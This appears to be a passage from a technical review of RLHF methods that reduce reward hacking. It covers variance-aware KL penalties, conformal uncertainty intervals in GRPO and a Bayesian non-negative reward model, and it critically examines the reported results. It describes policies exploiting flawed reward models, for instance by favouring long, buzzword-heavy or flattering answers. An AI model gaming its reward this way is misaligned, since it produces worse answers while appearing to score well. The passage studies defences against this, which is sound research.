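The usual KL penalty has the same strength for every answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies it by the variance σ² of the answer's reward. An ideally trained policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the answer's estimated reward and β sets the penalty's overall strength, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, the probability of an answer with a reward of 2 is multiplied by 7.4 before rescaling if the variance is 1, but by only 1.6 if the variance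 is 4.

They compared this method with ordinary PPO by training 80 policies with each. In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned from ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each, and a larger reward model provided the true score. In the other six, a language model such as Gemini gave each answer a range of possible scores between 1 and 100. The table shows the average true score and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model.

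| Policy and source of reward | Score, ordinary | Score, variance-aware | Worse than start, ordinary | Worse than start, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 | 28.36 | 29% | 24% |
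| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29% | 24% |

The new method didn't significantly change the average score in any of the experiments, but it made the results more consistent, so fewer policies ended up worse than the starting model. With GPT-2, the method required training ten reward models and running all of them on every answer.

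The six experiments with score ranges provide little evidence about overoptimisation. Each training reward was a random number from the range, and the true score was the midpoint, so the errors averaged out to zero for every answer and there were no consistently overrated answers for a policy to find. If the results were roughly normally distributed, training also raised the true score by less than a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. The GPT-2 experiment is more informative because its reward models could share errors that the larger model didn't make.

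*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different source of uncertainty: people compare some options much less often than others. The method represents the probability that an option beats an average one by a beta distribution based on its wins and losses. If all probabilities start out equally likely, an option that wins two comparisons out of two has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19. An option that wins 80 out of 100 has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it ranks higher despite its lower win rate.

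A reward model then learns a distribution over rewards from these estimates, and the policy maximises its average return in the worst cases. Xu and colleagues report that the method improved worst-case performance in mazes and robot control tasks, and also worked for fine-tuning language models.

### Conformal intervals inside GRPO

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

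Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, show how one bad score can distort this process. In one example, four answers respond to a request for a brief, practical tip. A useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66, which leads training to discourage the better answer.

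Their method, UARM, gives each score an interval. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and a separate set of scored answers shows how wide the interval must be to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. This is called conformal prediction. UARM converts the width into a noise variance and reduces the advantage of uncertain answers:

advantage = signal variance / (signal variance + the answer's noise variance) × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance).

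The signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for the others. The long answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the formula still uses the ordinary group mean, which the long answer's score has inflated to 9, so the useful answer remains below the mean and its advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores might correct this.

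Pan and colleagues did not report training a policy with UARM, although they state in the abstract that it reduces reward hacking. They tested how accurately it predicted held-out scores for the half of the answers it was most certain about. The table gives the share of variation in the scores that each method explained.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best earlier method | UARM |
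|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM beat the best earlier method by a small margin on all three datasets. It needs only one network, so Pan and colleagues expect little extra computation, but it sets aside 20 per cent of the training data for calibration. The guarantee on its intervals holds only if new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Training a policy changes the distribution of its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that a large shift could make the intervals unreliable.

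### A Bayesian reward made of separate factors

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) change how the reward model represents an answer. Their model, BNRM, describes each answer by 1,024 factors, each with a strength of zero or more. The reward is a weighted sum of these strengths. The weights are the same for all answers and also can't be negative.

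The model learns distributions over the factors' strengths and weights, with priors that favour values near zero. A factor that represents length, for example, can be strong in a long answer but have little effect on the reward if its weight is close to zero. On pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a standard model.

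In a best-of-N test, the gold score eventually fell with a standard reward model but not with BNRM. The researchers then used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter language models on 20,000 prompts. One comparison policy used the Skywork reward model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to make their own. The paper's averages for the starting and comparison models don't match its individual benchmark scores, so the table gives averages recalculated from those scores.

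| Average over eight benchmarks | Before training | Skywork reward | BNRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

BNRM raised the first model's average by 7.5 points, not by 12.2 as printed. Almost all of this gain came from two benchmarks, trivia questions (from 33 to 72) and reading comprehension (from 67 to 83). The other six scores rose by an average of 0.6 points. The second model gained only 0.2 points and did slightly worse than the one trained on the Skywork reward.

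The researchers also compared the trained Llama model's answers with those of the original. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers 50 per cent of the time and the original's 22 per cent, with ties in the rest. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained model's answers 51 per cent of the time and the original's 31 per cent. These results suggest that training helped, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from BNRM, because neither comparison included a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

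BNRM increased the training time of a reward model with 8 billion parameters only slightly, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours. An ensemble of five reward models would need about five times as much computation as a single model.

### Would a stronger pull do as well?

Uncertainty penalties and the KL penalty often discourage the same answers, since reward models tend to be least certain about answers that the starting model rarely gives. If a stronger KL penalty works equally well, an engineer doesn't need the extra reward models.

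A strong pull can make the uncertainty penalty almost irrelevant. Hahami and colleagues use a variance penalty of σ²/(2τ) and suggest setting τ equal to λ, the strength of the pull. For an answer with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is then 5 at λ = 0.1 but 0.05 at λ = 10.

In the earlier example, the KL penalty alone gives a gold score of at most about 0.25, because any penalty weak enough to make good answers common also makes flattering ones common. Adding an uncertainty penalty can raise the gold score further if an ensemble disagrees about the flattering answers. If the uncertainty penalty cuts their score from 3 to 0, the gold score at λ = 0.3 rises from −0.75 to 0.75.

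The penalty works only if the reward models in the ensemble give widely different scores to flattering answers and similar scores to good ones. If it also cuts the good answers' scores to 0, the policy doesn't improve.

Part of the effect of Banerjee and colleagues' method could come from a stronger KL penalty. As their algorithm is written, the penalty has a strength of 1 in ordinary PPO and σ², the variance of the answer's score, in the new method. An answer whose score ranges from 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so the new method would penalise it 33 times as strongly. Their main results don't include ordinary PPO with a uniformly stronger penalty.

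Still, a stronger pull doesn't easily explain the GPT-2 results. If the outcomes were roughly normally distributed, the starting model scored about 0.16, so the average gain was about 0.15 with ordinary PPO and 0.18 with the new method. The standard deviation was 0.28 with ordinary PPO and 0.11 with the new method. A uniformly stronger pull should shrink the gain and the spread by about the same proportion, so the new method's gain would have been only about 0.06. This reasoning could fail if the ordinary policies had already passed the peak of the gold score, because a stronger pull would then have raised their scores.

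A fair test would tune the KL penalty separately for a single reward model, the plain average of an ensemble, and the ensemble with an uncertainty penalty, then compare the best gold score each reaches. Current evidence better supports averaging several reward models than adding a penalty for their disagreement. The uncertainty penalty is most likely to be worthwhile when the KL penalty is weak and the ensemble's members have different pretraining.

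### Research by developers

Companies that develop language models have studied these methods. Eisenstein and colleagues did their ensemble research at Google, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues work at Apple. Researchers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, helped develop UARM. But research papers don't show whether a company uses a method to train its released models.

Pan and colleagues say that current reward models give a single score with no measure of confidence, and argue that ensembles require too much computation to use when training large language models. That computation may discourage developers from using ensembles, though a developer could use one without reporting it.
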